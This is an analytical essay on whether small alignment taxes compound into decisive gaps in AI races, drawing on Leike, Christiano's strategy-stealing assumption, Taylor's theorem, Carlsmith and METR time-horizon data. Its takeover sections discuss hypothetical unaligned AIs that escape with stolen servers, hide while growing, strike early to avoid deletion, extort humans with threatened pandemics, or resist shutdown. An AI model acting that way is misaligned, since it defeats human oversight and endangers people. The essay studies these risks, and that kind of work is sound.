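# Whether Small Alignment Taxes Compound into Decisive Gaps in Adversarial Competition

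## What an alignment tax is, and what it would mean for one to compound

An alignment tax is the extra money, time and computing power needed to build and run an AI system that reliably does what the people responsible for it intend, plus any performance lost, compared with an unaligned system of the same kind. Some authors call it a "safety tax". According to the entry on the term at LessWrong, a discussion site for AI safety research, the word "tax" can mislead because the burden is not only financial. The entry also describes two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. If alignment destroys all of a system's usefulness, the choice is between an unaligned AI and no AI at all.

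A 10% tax looks small next to either kind of ruin, and firms in most industries live with worse. AI development is unusual because developers use today's systems to build tomorrow's. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. If a careful developer's systems are slightly worse than a competitor's, they may also be slightly worse at building their successors, and the gap could then grow with every generation. It could also stay at 10% forever, which would be little more than a nuisance. Much of the dispute is about which of these happens, and whether either gap is enough to lose a contest.

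### What the tax consists of

The usual breakdown comes from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Jan Leike wrote while leading alignment work at OpenAI. He separates performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes.

A performance tax is the amount by which an aligned model performs worse on a task than the unaligned version. When OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, scores fell on some question-answering and translation tests. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in. Alignment training sometimes raises scores, which makes the tax negative.

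Development taxes cover the work of aligning a model, such as researchers' hours, computing power and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. He notes that most of this work does not depend on the size of the model, so the tax is proportionally smaller for larger models.

A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between when the raw model exists and when an acceptably aligned one is ready. For GPT-3, OpenAI's delay was about nine months. Reusable data and code later cut the delay to about three months, but Leike expected this reduction to be temporary because more capable models would need new alignment methods.

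Scores on a test are awkward to compare with money, so Leike converts performance taxes into computing power, or "compute". If the aligned model needs T% more compute at the time of use to get back to performance Z, the tax is T%. His illustration uses best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n answers and a selection step keeps the best. A developer who always has to sample twice does double the work, so the tax is 100%. Suppose instead that the aligned model needs four samples on 10% of tasks and one sample on the rest. The average task then takes 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the original compute, a tax of 30%. (Leike's post gave 40%; a reader pointed out that he had counted the four samples without subtracting the one the developer would have paid for anyway.)

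An alignment tax can be stated as extra resources used or as output lost, and the two figures are close only when the tax is small. If each task takes 10% more compute, a fixed amount of compute completes about 91% as many tasks, which is a 9% loss of output. If each task takes 100% more compute, output falls by half, not by the 100% that would leave nothing.

How much an alignment tax matters depends on what the taxed system is for. In a market where customers can easily switch suppliers, Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though he conceded that the products differed in other ways. For an AI system doing alignment research, with no competitor for the same job, he could imagine tolerating a tax of 10x or even 100x.

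### Level and rate, time and ratio

Leike's three kinds describe the form a tax takes but leave open whether it has lasting effects, which requires a different distinction. A *level handicap* lowers what a side can do at any moment but leaves its growth rate alone. With a tax of 10%, the careful developer has 90% of its competitor's capability both this year and in ten years. A *rate handicap* slows improvement itself. If the competitor's capability doubles nine times in three years and the careful developer manages 10% fewer doublings, the competitor's capability grows 512-fold and the careful developer's about 274-fold. The careful developer is then at 54% of its competitor's level and still falling behind.

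When people say that an alignment tax compounds, they mean that it slows a developer's rate of progress. For example, a three-month delay for alignment work on each new model may or may not compound, depending on whether the next model has to wait. If development of the next model continues in the meantime, the developer stays three months behind. If the developer can't start on the next model until the current one is safe to use, the delays add up to fifteen months after five models.

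Leike mentions compounding once, in a passage that puzzled at least one reader. He supposes that developers use AI to do the alignment work for each new generation, and that this work would cost 1% of the new system's budget if the AI doing it carried no tax. Even a 1,000% tax would only raise the share to 11%, which a developer could afford. But he says the taxes will compound if the performance tax on the new generation is much higher than the tax on the current one. He doesn't work through an example, but suppose the new generation needs eleven times the compute on top of the elevenfold burden it inherits. The multiplier would then be 121, and the work that would cost 1% of the system's budget without a tax would cost 121% of it.

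Leads need a similar distinction. A *time lead* is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, and a *ratio lead* is how many times more capable the leader is now. A developer four months ahead is twice as capable as its follower if capability doubles every four months, but only about one and a half times as capable if it doubles every seven. So when progress accelerates, a constant time lead becomes a growing ratio lead. There is dispute over which kind of lead decides a contest. The first to finish wins a patent race, however narrow the margin, while a battle presumably depends more on how much stronger one side is at the time.

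### Who is competing, and what it would mean to lose

The question arises in two different contests. In one, a careful developer or state competes with a less careful one. Both sides consist of people using AI systems, and they interact in the usual ways, through trade, hiring, imitation, espionage and negotiation. The careful side may even persuade the other to accept the tax too.

In the other contest, an unaligned AI system is already at large, gathering money, computing power or influence for its own ends, and people are trying to contain it with the help of AI systems they have aligned. Persuasion and regulation look much less promising here, and losing could be permanent, but the defenders may begin with control of nearly everything, including the data centres, the factories and the police. In both contests, "the careful side" will mean the side that pays the alignment tax and "the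 rival" the side that does not.

A company that loses to a competitor may lose only customers. The greater fear is that someone will gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how someone might gain one, observes that much thinking about AI policy assumes that an actor with a sufficiently more advanced AI could disempower every opponent.

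The definition gives no number for "sufficiently". The EA Forum's short entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the notion is relative to circumstances, so a technology that could dominate the world of the year 1000 might fall well short today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the winner might have to be safe from every later attack. A rival could therefore be far too weak to rule the world but still strong enough to wreck it, so an argument that the careful side would keep the upper hand in a contest for domination does not automatically apply to preventing destruction.

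### A running example

One set of numbers makes the arguments easier to compare. The careful side has nine times its rival's resources (a resource ratio, R, of 9), or 90% of their combined resources. Its alignment tax, τ, is 10%. Without the tax, capability doubles every four months.

Suppose, very crudely, that capability is proportional to resources. Before the tax, the careful side would then be nine times as capable as the other side, a lead of 3.17 doublings, or a little under thirteen months. If the tax is a level handicap, it cuts the ratio from 9 to 8.1 and the time lead by about eighteen days, and the loss doesn't grow after that. If it is a rate handicap, the lead starts at nine to one and shrinks every month.

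The nine and the 10% are assumptions, but the four months comes from measurements of task length, or "time horizon", a measure devised by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven earlier. It reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half and that Claude Opus 4.6, a year later, managed twelve-hour tasks, which is three doublings in twelve months.

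The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar figure in May 2026. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* it fitted its own curve to METR's data, using a stricter 80% success standard, and got 4.2 months, or 4 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included. On its own hacking tasks, AISI had estimated 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. Two models released since then had beaten even the faster trend.

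Later work has not overturned the doubling time, but it has made the measurements look less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Nine days later an independent analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's calculation allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test for the possibility that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could alter the doubling time too.

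The harder objection is that test tasks are tidier than real ones. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November report on its own research, estimates that in October agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates are far below what the tests would suggest for the best models. But the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete at that modest success rate at least doubled in seven months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, finds that the task length at 80% success in OpenAI's internal data grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations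 of the chart predicted.

If Naam is right about the work that matters, four months is too short a doubling time. The example still mostly holds, because with a slower doubling time everything takes longer but the same things happen per doubling. At seven months, the level handicap reduces the careful side's lead by about a month instead of eighteen days, and a rate handicap takes proportionally longer to have the same effect.

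More important, the length of the tasks an AI can handle does not measure its owner's power. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) says that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. It adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. AISI likewise says that its results do not show how hacking skills would carry over to defended, real-world systems. An AI that handles tasks twice as long does not give its owner twice the income or twice the army, so the four-month figure only illustrates how quickly a gap might open and cannot be used to predict who would win.

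### Three positions

People who accept these definitions still disagree about the outcome. Some think small handicaps become decisive because AI speeds up its own improvement, and a modest lead can settle a contest permanently once it has grown or been used at the right moment. Others reply that a careful side with most of the world's resources can copy what works, trade, and join forces against a dangerous rival, so a 10% tax slightly reduces the careful side's share of influence without changing the outcome. Still others doubt the premise. They argue that the handicap is already small, that research will shrink it further, and that a system its owners can trust may turn out to be more useful than one they can't.

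## The case that small handicaps become decisive

The fear is that small differences in how fast two sides gain intelligence and power soon become enormous differences in how much they have. If a leading system's abilities grow faster than new ideas spread through the economy, everyone else will be copying an outdated version. Four mechanisms might open such a gap: faster iteration, self-improvement, gains that make further gains easier, and a rival's willingness to make moves the other side won't.

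### More cycles in the same time

Developers improve AI systems by building a model, testing it, working out what went wrong and building another. Suppose two developers start with equally capable systems, and each cycle doubles capability. One developer takes four months per cycle. The other does alignment work that makes each cycle 10% longer, so it takes 4.4 months. After 44 months, the first developer has finished eleven cycles and the second has finished ten, so the first developer's system is twice as capable. After 88 months it is four times as capable, even though alignment work still adds only 10% to each cycle.

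Each cycle may also turn up a way to make later cycles cheaper. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called such finds "compute multipliers" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of January 2025. A 2x multiplier lets a developer spend $5 million to train a model that would have cost $10 million. Every leading company, he wrote, regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x ones, and occasionally a 10x one. Because a smarter model is worth so much, the companies put the savings back into training and spend as much as before, or more.

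A rival that iterates faster needs more than eleven years to catch up with a careful side that has nine times its resources, because it has to make up 3.17 doublings and gains one every 44 months.

### Models that help build the next

The gap opens much faster if better models speed up AI development itself, because a developer with slightly worse models then also falls behind in building their successors. This loop can speed up or die down. Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, but once AI systems do the research, better software also supplies more effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. The software is probably improving faster, which in the study's model means that progress accelerates. The first systems able to automate AI development completely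 could then produce far more advanced ones within months, even with no extra computing power. Forethought also examines whether this might be prevented by a fixed stock of computing power, which limits how many experiments can run at once, or by the time it takes to train each new generation of models.

An invented example shows how much the acceleration matters. Suppose the two sides start with equal capability, each of the rival's doublings takes 10% less time than the one before (4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24), and each doubling takes the careful side 10% longer than it takes the rival. The table gives the rival's capability as a multiple of the careful side's, both in this case and in the steady case.

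| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes the rival 4 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 1.3 | 2.3 | about 50 |

The tax is the same in both rows, and for most of the first two years an observer might not notice which row applied. By the end of the third year, the accelerating rival has doubled its capability nearly 22 times, an almost four-million-fold increase, so growth might well hit some limit before then.

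Amodei had this loop in mind when he argued for keeping advanced chips from China. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, Amodei wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He thought it unclear whether the American lead would last, and called the durable advantage "at least the possibility". He was writing about a lead that came from chips, but the loop would work the same way for a developer that got ahead by skipping alignment work.

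The same acceleration would also help a careful developer that was already ahead. Suppose the careful side in the accelerating example starts with nine times the rival's capability. It is then more than three doublings ahead, and because later doublings take less time, it pulls away despite the tax. With these numbers, the careful side pulls away if its starting lead is more than about 1.9 to 1, and the rival overtakes it if the lead is smaller.

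Self-improvement therefore threatens the careful side most when the leading AI projects are close together. They may be close even if the careful side is much richer. The nine-to-one figure includes everything the careful side owns, such as land, factories and armies. If little of that wealth goes into AI research, its best project may be only slightly ahead of the rival's, or behind.

### Winnings that buy further winnings

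A developer with a slightly better product earns more, so it can hire more people and buy more chips. It can also buy things unrelated to research, such as political influence.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of this kind across the whole economy. Companies that replace people with AI systems grow richer. They use the money to push policy and public opinion towards further replacement, which makes them richer still. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage, because AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment and supply than people can. Investors then move their capital to the firms that grow more easily.

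Other pressures add to the cost of keeping people involved. Employers must pay human workers a minimum wage, meet safety standards and make social security contributions, but they have few similar obligations for AI systems. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, so a firm that still wanted human overseers in ten years might struggle to find any.

In this account, nobody has to seize power and capability doesn't have to jump. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the outcome. In their scenario, however, humanity as a whole loses, rather than a careful firm losing to a careless one. The argument applies to a contest between firms or states only if oversight costs enough to affect who wins customers and capital. A firm under that pressure might also stop paying for oversight, a possibility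 researchers have explored in formal models of AI races.

Reinvestment can turn a level handicap into a rate handicap, even if the tax never slows the careful side's research directly, because the careful side receives a smaller share of the money each round. If customers and investors divide their money in proportion to what each side achieved in the previous round, and the tax cuts the careful side's achievement by 10%, then a careful side that starts with 9 times its rival's resources has 8.1 times as much after one round, 7.3 after two and 6.6 after three. The two sides have equal resources after 21 rounds, which takes 21 years if a round lasts a year and seven years if it lasts four months.

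### Moves the careful side will not copy

Even if aligning AI took no extra effort, the careful side might be at a disadvantage because of its values. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the tax that comes from the difficulty of aligning AI from the tax that comes from the content of good values. It may be hard to aim an AI system at goodness, perhaps because goodness is harder to measure than clicks. Technical research might solve that problem. But a system that refuses to lie, cheat or steal gives up some ways of winning, even if it was easy to teach it to refuse.

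He argues against the strategy-stealing assumption, Paul Christiano's premise that a group of humans with aligned AI can do whatever a similarly sized unaligned AI can do to gain influence. For example, a utilitarian competing with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips can gather resources in all the same ways and behave differently only when the time comes to use them.

Carlsmith lists several ways this could break down. The most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which a good agent objects to directly. A good agent may have to protect frail biological humans. It may spend effort keeping its values from drifting, while its rival doesn't mind what its successors want. Others may be harder to persuade of good values than of bad ones. And an agent that never reflects may gain ground by doing things it would regret if it thought about them.

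The hardest case for Carlsmith is a "locust", an agent that wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and has no further use for them. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would think this crazy, since it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips, and would gladly sign an agreement against burning galaxies. Locusts would refuse because they like burning things. He therefore distinguishes this problem from an ordinary arms race, in which every party would prefer smaller arsenals and coordination could in principle help them all.

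A 1% advantage in speed can be decisive without compounding. If galaxies go to whoever arrives first and both sides set out together, the locusts win every race in which they are faster. A century's head start would help the slower side little, because it would lose its lead after about ten thousand years of travel, and the nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away.

Carlsmith has doubts about the example. The outcome depends on the physics of space travel, in which he claims no expertise, and he knows people who are confident that defenders would have the advantage in space. One commenter on the transcript put the chance of a defensive advantage at perhaps 80%, and so guessed that unrestrained competition with locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

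In the discussion after the talk, Carlsmith also admitted the argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he can choose whichever opponent gives good values the most trouble. Real competition might never produce that opponent. Bad agents can also have scruples, or weak creatures of their own to protect. He also doesn't think competitiveness is a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. But he thinks the worry about refusing to be ruthless has some force whatever the rival's exact values are.

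He concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. The classic remedy is to prevent dangerously competitive agents from arising or growing too strong, and he thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this. Such prevention could require limits on reproduction, technology or military power, and the amount of central control this would take frightens him.

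### From a gap to control

In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* (2023), Eli Tyre imagines two AI systems fighting with drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other 150, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent system needs to make up the difference. He presumes that in some games a small advantage in intelligence makes up for a vast shortage of material, while in others the better-supplied side reliably wins. A nine-to-one advantage in drones could therefore matter very little or be nearly decisive. Tyre argues that the more real conflicts favour intelligence, the stronger the case for a "pivotal act", a drastic step taken early to stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

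Equal capability might not be safe either. Amodei thought that China, even with AI no better than America's, could probably direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses, which together with its large industrial base could help it take a commanding lead. A careful side that uses its AI for medicine and consumer goods might lose to a rival that uses all of its AI for weapons. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has also argued that faster progress makes a lead of a given length more valuable, so a lead of months might matter as much as a lead of decades once did.

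### The argument in five premises

Against a careful side that starts well ahead, the argument needs all of the following.

1. The careful side pays the tax again in every cycle. People who think the handicap is small or temporary deny this.
2. Gains from each cycle feed the next, so the tax slows the careful side's growth. People in either opposing camp can accept that AI helps to build AI and still doubt this, because a tax on using today's model may do little to delay tomorrow's.
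3. Copying does not close the gap. Those who put their faith in resources and cooperation disagree, because ideas leak, staff change jobs and a leader that wants to grow has to trade.
4. The gap becomes control before growth hits limits. The same people expect others to notice a dangerous rival and combine against it while they are still stronger.
5. The careful side's starting advantage does not outweigh all this. They reject this premise too.

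If two developers start a race level, neither has a starting advantage to overcome, so the argument depends on only the other four premises. An unaligned AI system that escapes with a few stolen servers would have to overcome a starting disadvantage far worse than nine to one.

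## The case that larger resources and cooperation outweigh the handicap

If an unaligned AI system holds 1% of the world's resources, a natural first guess is that it will end up with about 1% of the influence over the long-run future. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains the reasoning behind this guess and describes eleven ways it could go wrong. He thinks the guess is close enough to the truth to plan around.

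### Ninety-nine groups against one

Suppose an unaligned AI holds 1% of all resources and humans with aligned AI hold the other 99%. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the unaligned AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each of the hundred competitors can expect a hundredth of the total, and the humans together can expect to keep 99%.

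The strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith disputes, is that the groups can match the AI in this way. Christiano adds that the influence they gain has to be flexible, because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. They need things that serve many purposes, such as money or land, so they can decide later how to use them.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about board games. In some symmetric games, the second player can't have a sure win, because the first player could have used the same strategy. Christiano likewise pictures an aligned AI using whatever procedure its rival used to find a strategy, rather than watching the rival and copying each move, so it need not be a step behind.

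The strategy-stealing assumption looks most plausible for gathering resources, since an aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different account. It is harder to defend in politics, where a group can gain by working mainly with people who share its values. A majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but not the other way round. In a parliament with obscure rules, some manoeuvres may help only one set of values, so the majority might have to set up a fairer one. Christiano admits he has no clean argument for the assumption and offers it as a reasonable default.

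He also thinks that a delay in colonising space would lose almost none of the resources available there, because human decisions might change the start date by decades, while the stars change over vastly longer periods. But a late start could still affect who gets those resources if, as in Carlsmith's locust example, whoever arrives first takes everything.

### Taylor's theorem

The symmetry argument rests on a result that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her games, each player chooses an action, and each player's share of a prize depends on everyone's actions and some unknown facts about the world. No share is negative and the shares always add up to 1, hence "unit-sum". The games are also symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions jointly, possibly at random.

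Her theorem applies to a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. If the coalition knows how the others choose their actions, it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown facts turn out to be. In the running example, the careful side has nine-tenths of the resources, so k is 10. It divides into nine groups the size of its rival, and each group independently picks its actions with the same probabilities as the rival. The nine groups and the rival then have equal expected shares, so the rival's can't be more than a tenth.

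The guarantee rises in steps, so a coalition with just under nine-tenths of the players can count on only eight-ninths of the prize. A commenter pointed out that the theorem can't be improved, because in some games a coalition with almost two-thirds of the players can't get more than half the prize. For a side ahead by nine to one, missing a step lowers the guarantee by only about one percentage point.

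A majority can sometimes win far more than its proportional share. Taylor describes a game in which every player picks a number and those who picked the majority's number divide the prize. If a majority secretly agrees on a random number, it takes nearly everything, because outsiders can only guess. This strategy depends on secrecy, and a small group may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. The guarantee of a proportional share is more robust, because each group that copies the rival needs to keep secrets only among its own members, as the rival does.

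It is harder to say what copying would mean outside a game. The best way to gain resources depends on where you are and what you have. If a rival buys the land beside its factory, copying that purchase doesn't help someone whose factory is in another country. Taylor therefore treats an "action" as a method for turning one's own situation into a plan. She says it isn't obvious how to infer such a method from another agent's behaviour, and leaves the question open.

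### Where a tax enters

If each human group has a 10% alignment tax, making it only 90% as effective as the unaligned AI, a group and the AI can take the same action and get different shares. This breaks the symmetry, so Taylor's theorem no longer guarantees anything.

Estimating the loss requires an assumption about how effectiveness turns into influence, and the simplest is that each side's share of influence is proportional to its effectiveness. The 99 groups then count as 89.1 against the AI's 1, and the humans keep 98.9% instead of 99%. In the running example, the careful side's nine groups count as 8.1, and it keeps 89.0% instead of 90%. A one-time tax would have to reach 89% before the rival had equal influence in the running example, and 99% in Christiano's.

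If the tax applies to the groups in every round, the ratio of their resources to the rival's falls by a tenth each time, as in the earlier reinvestment example. The table gives the careful side's share of the total.

| Rounds of tax paid | Starting at 99 to 1 | Starting at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 75.8% |
| 20 | 92.3% | 52.2% |
| 44 | 49.0% | 8.0% |

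A larger majority delays the careful side's loss but doesn't prevent it. Multiplying that side's starting resources by ten gives it about 22 more rounds, regardless of how much it had before. So the strategy-stealing argument easily holds under a one-time tax, even a very heavy one. If the tax slows growth, a majority has only a limited time to do something else.

### Stopping the rival instead of matching it

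Christiano also argues that a large human coalition, as the majority, could stop a minority from doing harm instead of copying it. For example, if unaligned AI systems gained ground by saving more than people do, the majority could tax savers. In a comment summarising the essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah adds that people could coordinate to shut down any unaligned system.

If that is right, a recurring tax may not matter much. A majority that starts at 99 to 1 still has 92% of the resources after twenty rounds, and it has to defeat this rival only once, though others may follow. To do that, it would have to notice the danger, agree on a response and have the means to carry it out while it was still much stronger.

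*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how a majority could fail at this. If developers learn to build AI that follows orders and nobody prevents others from building it too, many parties would soon own systems that can improve themselves. The essay compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma played once by many players, where the first to attack probably wins because it can hide while it grows more capable. It also acknowledges good arguments that this outcome isn't inevitable. A single unaligned AI that stayed hidden would pose a similar problem, because people couldn't destroy it before it attacked if they didn't know it existed.

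*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* suggests that some AIs would not be willing to wait, even though waiting would make it easier to hide. An AI that expects its developers to delete or replace it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat, and so may act while it is much weaker than humanity. Others might act early because they overestimate their chances. If so, people would face their first hostile systems while those systems were weak, when a majority's resources help most.

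Weak challengers would also help explain how the contest could start at 99 to 1, which puzzled Shah. He usually worried about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AI anyway, and he would expect those systems to end up with most of the resources. He thought Christiano's starting point was more likely if people had mostly solved alignment and a few unaligned systems appeared through accident or malice.

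### Handicaps besides the engineering tax

Christiano considers unsolved alignment the most important of the eleven possible failures. If every highly capable AI inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips. The alignment tax would effectively be 100%, and larger resources could not make up for it. His argument therefore assumes that alignment research has already largely succeeded.

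People also spend most of their resources on things other than the future. Christiano supposes that the AI puts all its resources into long-run influence while humans put in a tenth of theirs. The humans' 99% of resources then counts as 9.9%, against the AI's 1%, so the AI gets nearly 10% of the influence instead of 1%. This is equivalent to a 90% tax on the humans. In the running example, the careful side's nine-to-one advantage would become 0.9 to 1, and it would lose its majority even with no alignment tax.

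Christiano calls people's desire to consume some of their resources a one-time advantage for the AI. He suggests counting only the part of their preferences that concerns the long term, as if humanity were a large group that consumes and a small group that saves. The savers start with less, but their resources can then grow as fast as the AI's. The loss happens only once if people set aside a fund and leave it alone, but it recurs if they draw on the fund every year. Suppose that investments return 10% a year, the AI reinvests all of its return and humans reinvest a tenth of theirs. The AI's resources then grow by 10% a year and the humans' by 1%, so humans who start with 99 times the AI's resources lose their lead after 54 years.

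AI systems might also cooperate more easily than people do. An AI's goals may be simple enough to write down, so several systems could agree on an explicit compromise and pursue it as one. Humans who don't yet know what they want would have to set up institutions to govern whatever they owned jointly. The unaligned 1% could then be one efficient coalition, while people couldn't form 99 others like it. Christiano notes that the damage can't exceed what a coalition gains from working together, and thinks that people have adequate ways of sharing control. Wei Dai, whom he credits with raising the problem, replied that both coordination and governance may be hard.

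Another weakness is that an aligned AI has to keep its people alive, partly because it needs them to tell it what they want. An AI that cares only about paperclips can exploit this by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on. Machines may be vulnerable too, since they rely on complicated infrastructure that people could attack. Christiano thinks that in an emergency people could be put into cold storage and revived later, though most people would hate a world where that was necessary, and he thinks it almost certainly won't be.

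A rival that doesn't mind destroying the world can take risks that others won't. Christiano doubts that this matters much when the risk is of an accident, because he thinks causing extinction on purpose is much easier. Dai pointed out that some people want to end all life, for example to end suffering, and might build AI for that purpose. Christiano agreed that they would have an advantage.

Threats are more troubling, and Christiano says he could imagine them being a big deal. In his example, agents with 1% of the resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't credibly make the same threat, because it has far more to lose. It keeps 50% if it gives in, and either 99% or nothing if it refuses. A majority that simply maximises its expected share should therefore give in once it thinks the chance that the threat is real is above 49.5%. If the minority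 asks for only a tenth, a chance of just over 9% is enough. A firm policy of ignoring threats might discourage people from making them, if they believed the policy. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the shares always add up to 1, and in a destroyed world they add up to 0.

Small groups can also gain from the majority's good behaviour. Lukas Finnveden observed in a comment on the essay that everyone benefits from efforts to prevent extinction, but a small group has less reason to pay for them. If the majority pays the whole cost every year while its rival spends its own money on growth, the majority has a handicap unrelated to how it builds its AI.

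### Dai's objection about deference

Dai's main objection is to the safety method. Many alignment researchers, Christiano among them, want AI that is "corrigible", meaning it accepts correction and lets people shut it down. In Christiano's version, the AI serves its user's short-term preferences instead of pursuing a long-term goal of its own. Dai argued that such an AI will defer to its user even when the user is mistaken, and that one common mistake is failing to understand a subtle plan. An unaligned rival has no user to satisfy and can plan for its own ends with superhuman skill.

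Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he meant something closer to "make me money and keep me in control of it" than to an instruction like starting a car company because someone has heard that they are profitable. The AI could work out the means, using everything an unaligned AI would know about which resources are worth having. If the user expected what others were gathering to prove more valuable, an AI that served the user well would gather it too.

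Dai answered with an analogy to chess. Someone playing against a superhuman program may see that it is gaining better positions and still have no way to do the same, short of handing every move to another program that plays to win. Dai also suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that his AI would be safe and much more broadly when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano said that the narrow designs Dai had in mind were only steps in training, and that the finished AI would learn from a still smarter one and serve the preferences its user would have on reflection.

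That raised a different worry, that an AI acting on what its user would want on reflection might resist being switched off if it concluded that the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano allowed that people may want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a precaution, even if they wouldn't prefer it on reflection. The exchange ended without agreement, and neither estimated how large the handicap might be.

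Dai seems right that the handicap exists, at least for strict forms of deference. An AI that waits for a person to understand and approve each plan will miss some of the plans its rival can use. A looser arrangement removes much of this handicap but makes it less certain that people can correct the AI. The handicap may also grow, because human judgement improves slowly and a rival gains more by ignoring that judgement as AI gets better. In that case deference would work more like a rate handicap than a level handicap.

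### How close to true the assumption has to be

Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true" but that people can basically act as if it were, and then study how it could fail. In a poll later attached to the essay, readers estimated how likely the approximation was to be good enough to act on. Only four of the 23 respondents gave a figure above 50%, and the median was 28%. AI safety researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Byrnes gave 21% and 20%. The poll isn't strong evidence because respondents chose whether to answer, but it shows that the essay left many interested readers unconvinced.

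Sceptics can accept nearly all of Christiano's list of exceptions and still reject his conclusion. On this view, the exceptions are so many and so serious that the assumption is almost totally false and reasoning from it wastes time. An unaligned AI can start wars, pandemics and famines that hurt people far more than any response would hurt it. Humans, meanwhile, quarrel among themselves, obey laws and taboos, and keep their own AI cautious by requiring human approval. Several of these handicaps apply at once, and a 10% engineering tax may be among the smallest.

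In his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes doubts that well-behaved systems under human control could protect everyone from badly behaved ones. ("AGI", or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.) Effective defence might require actions that are illegal or politically unthinkable, and the people in charge might not trust their own AI with enough freedom to carry them out.

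A majority that recognised an emergency in time could relax some of its rules, as governments do in wartime, so laws and taboos might handicap it less than they seem to. But looser rules would not help much if attack took far fewer resources than defence. An AI with 1% of the world's resources might need only one pathogen, while whoever held the other 99% would have to protect everyone from it.

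## The case that the handicap is small, temporary or an advantage

Both arguments so far depend on the careful side having a lasting handicap of about 10%. Some people doubt that it does, because they think much alignment work makes a system more useful, research reduces the handicap from the rest, and a developer who skips the work has to deal with accidents and repairs later. If they are right, the careful side is only slightly behind, and its care may even put it ahead.

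### Alignment that pays for itself

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. RLHF began as an alignment technique. According to AE Studio's 2025 essay on AI policy in Washington, *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, the leading companies now use it mainly because they couldn't compete without it.

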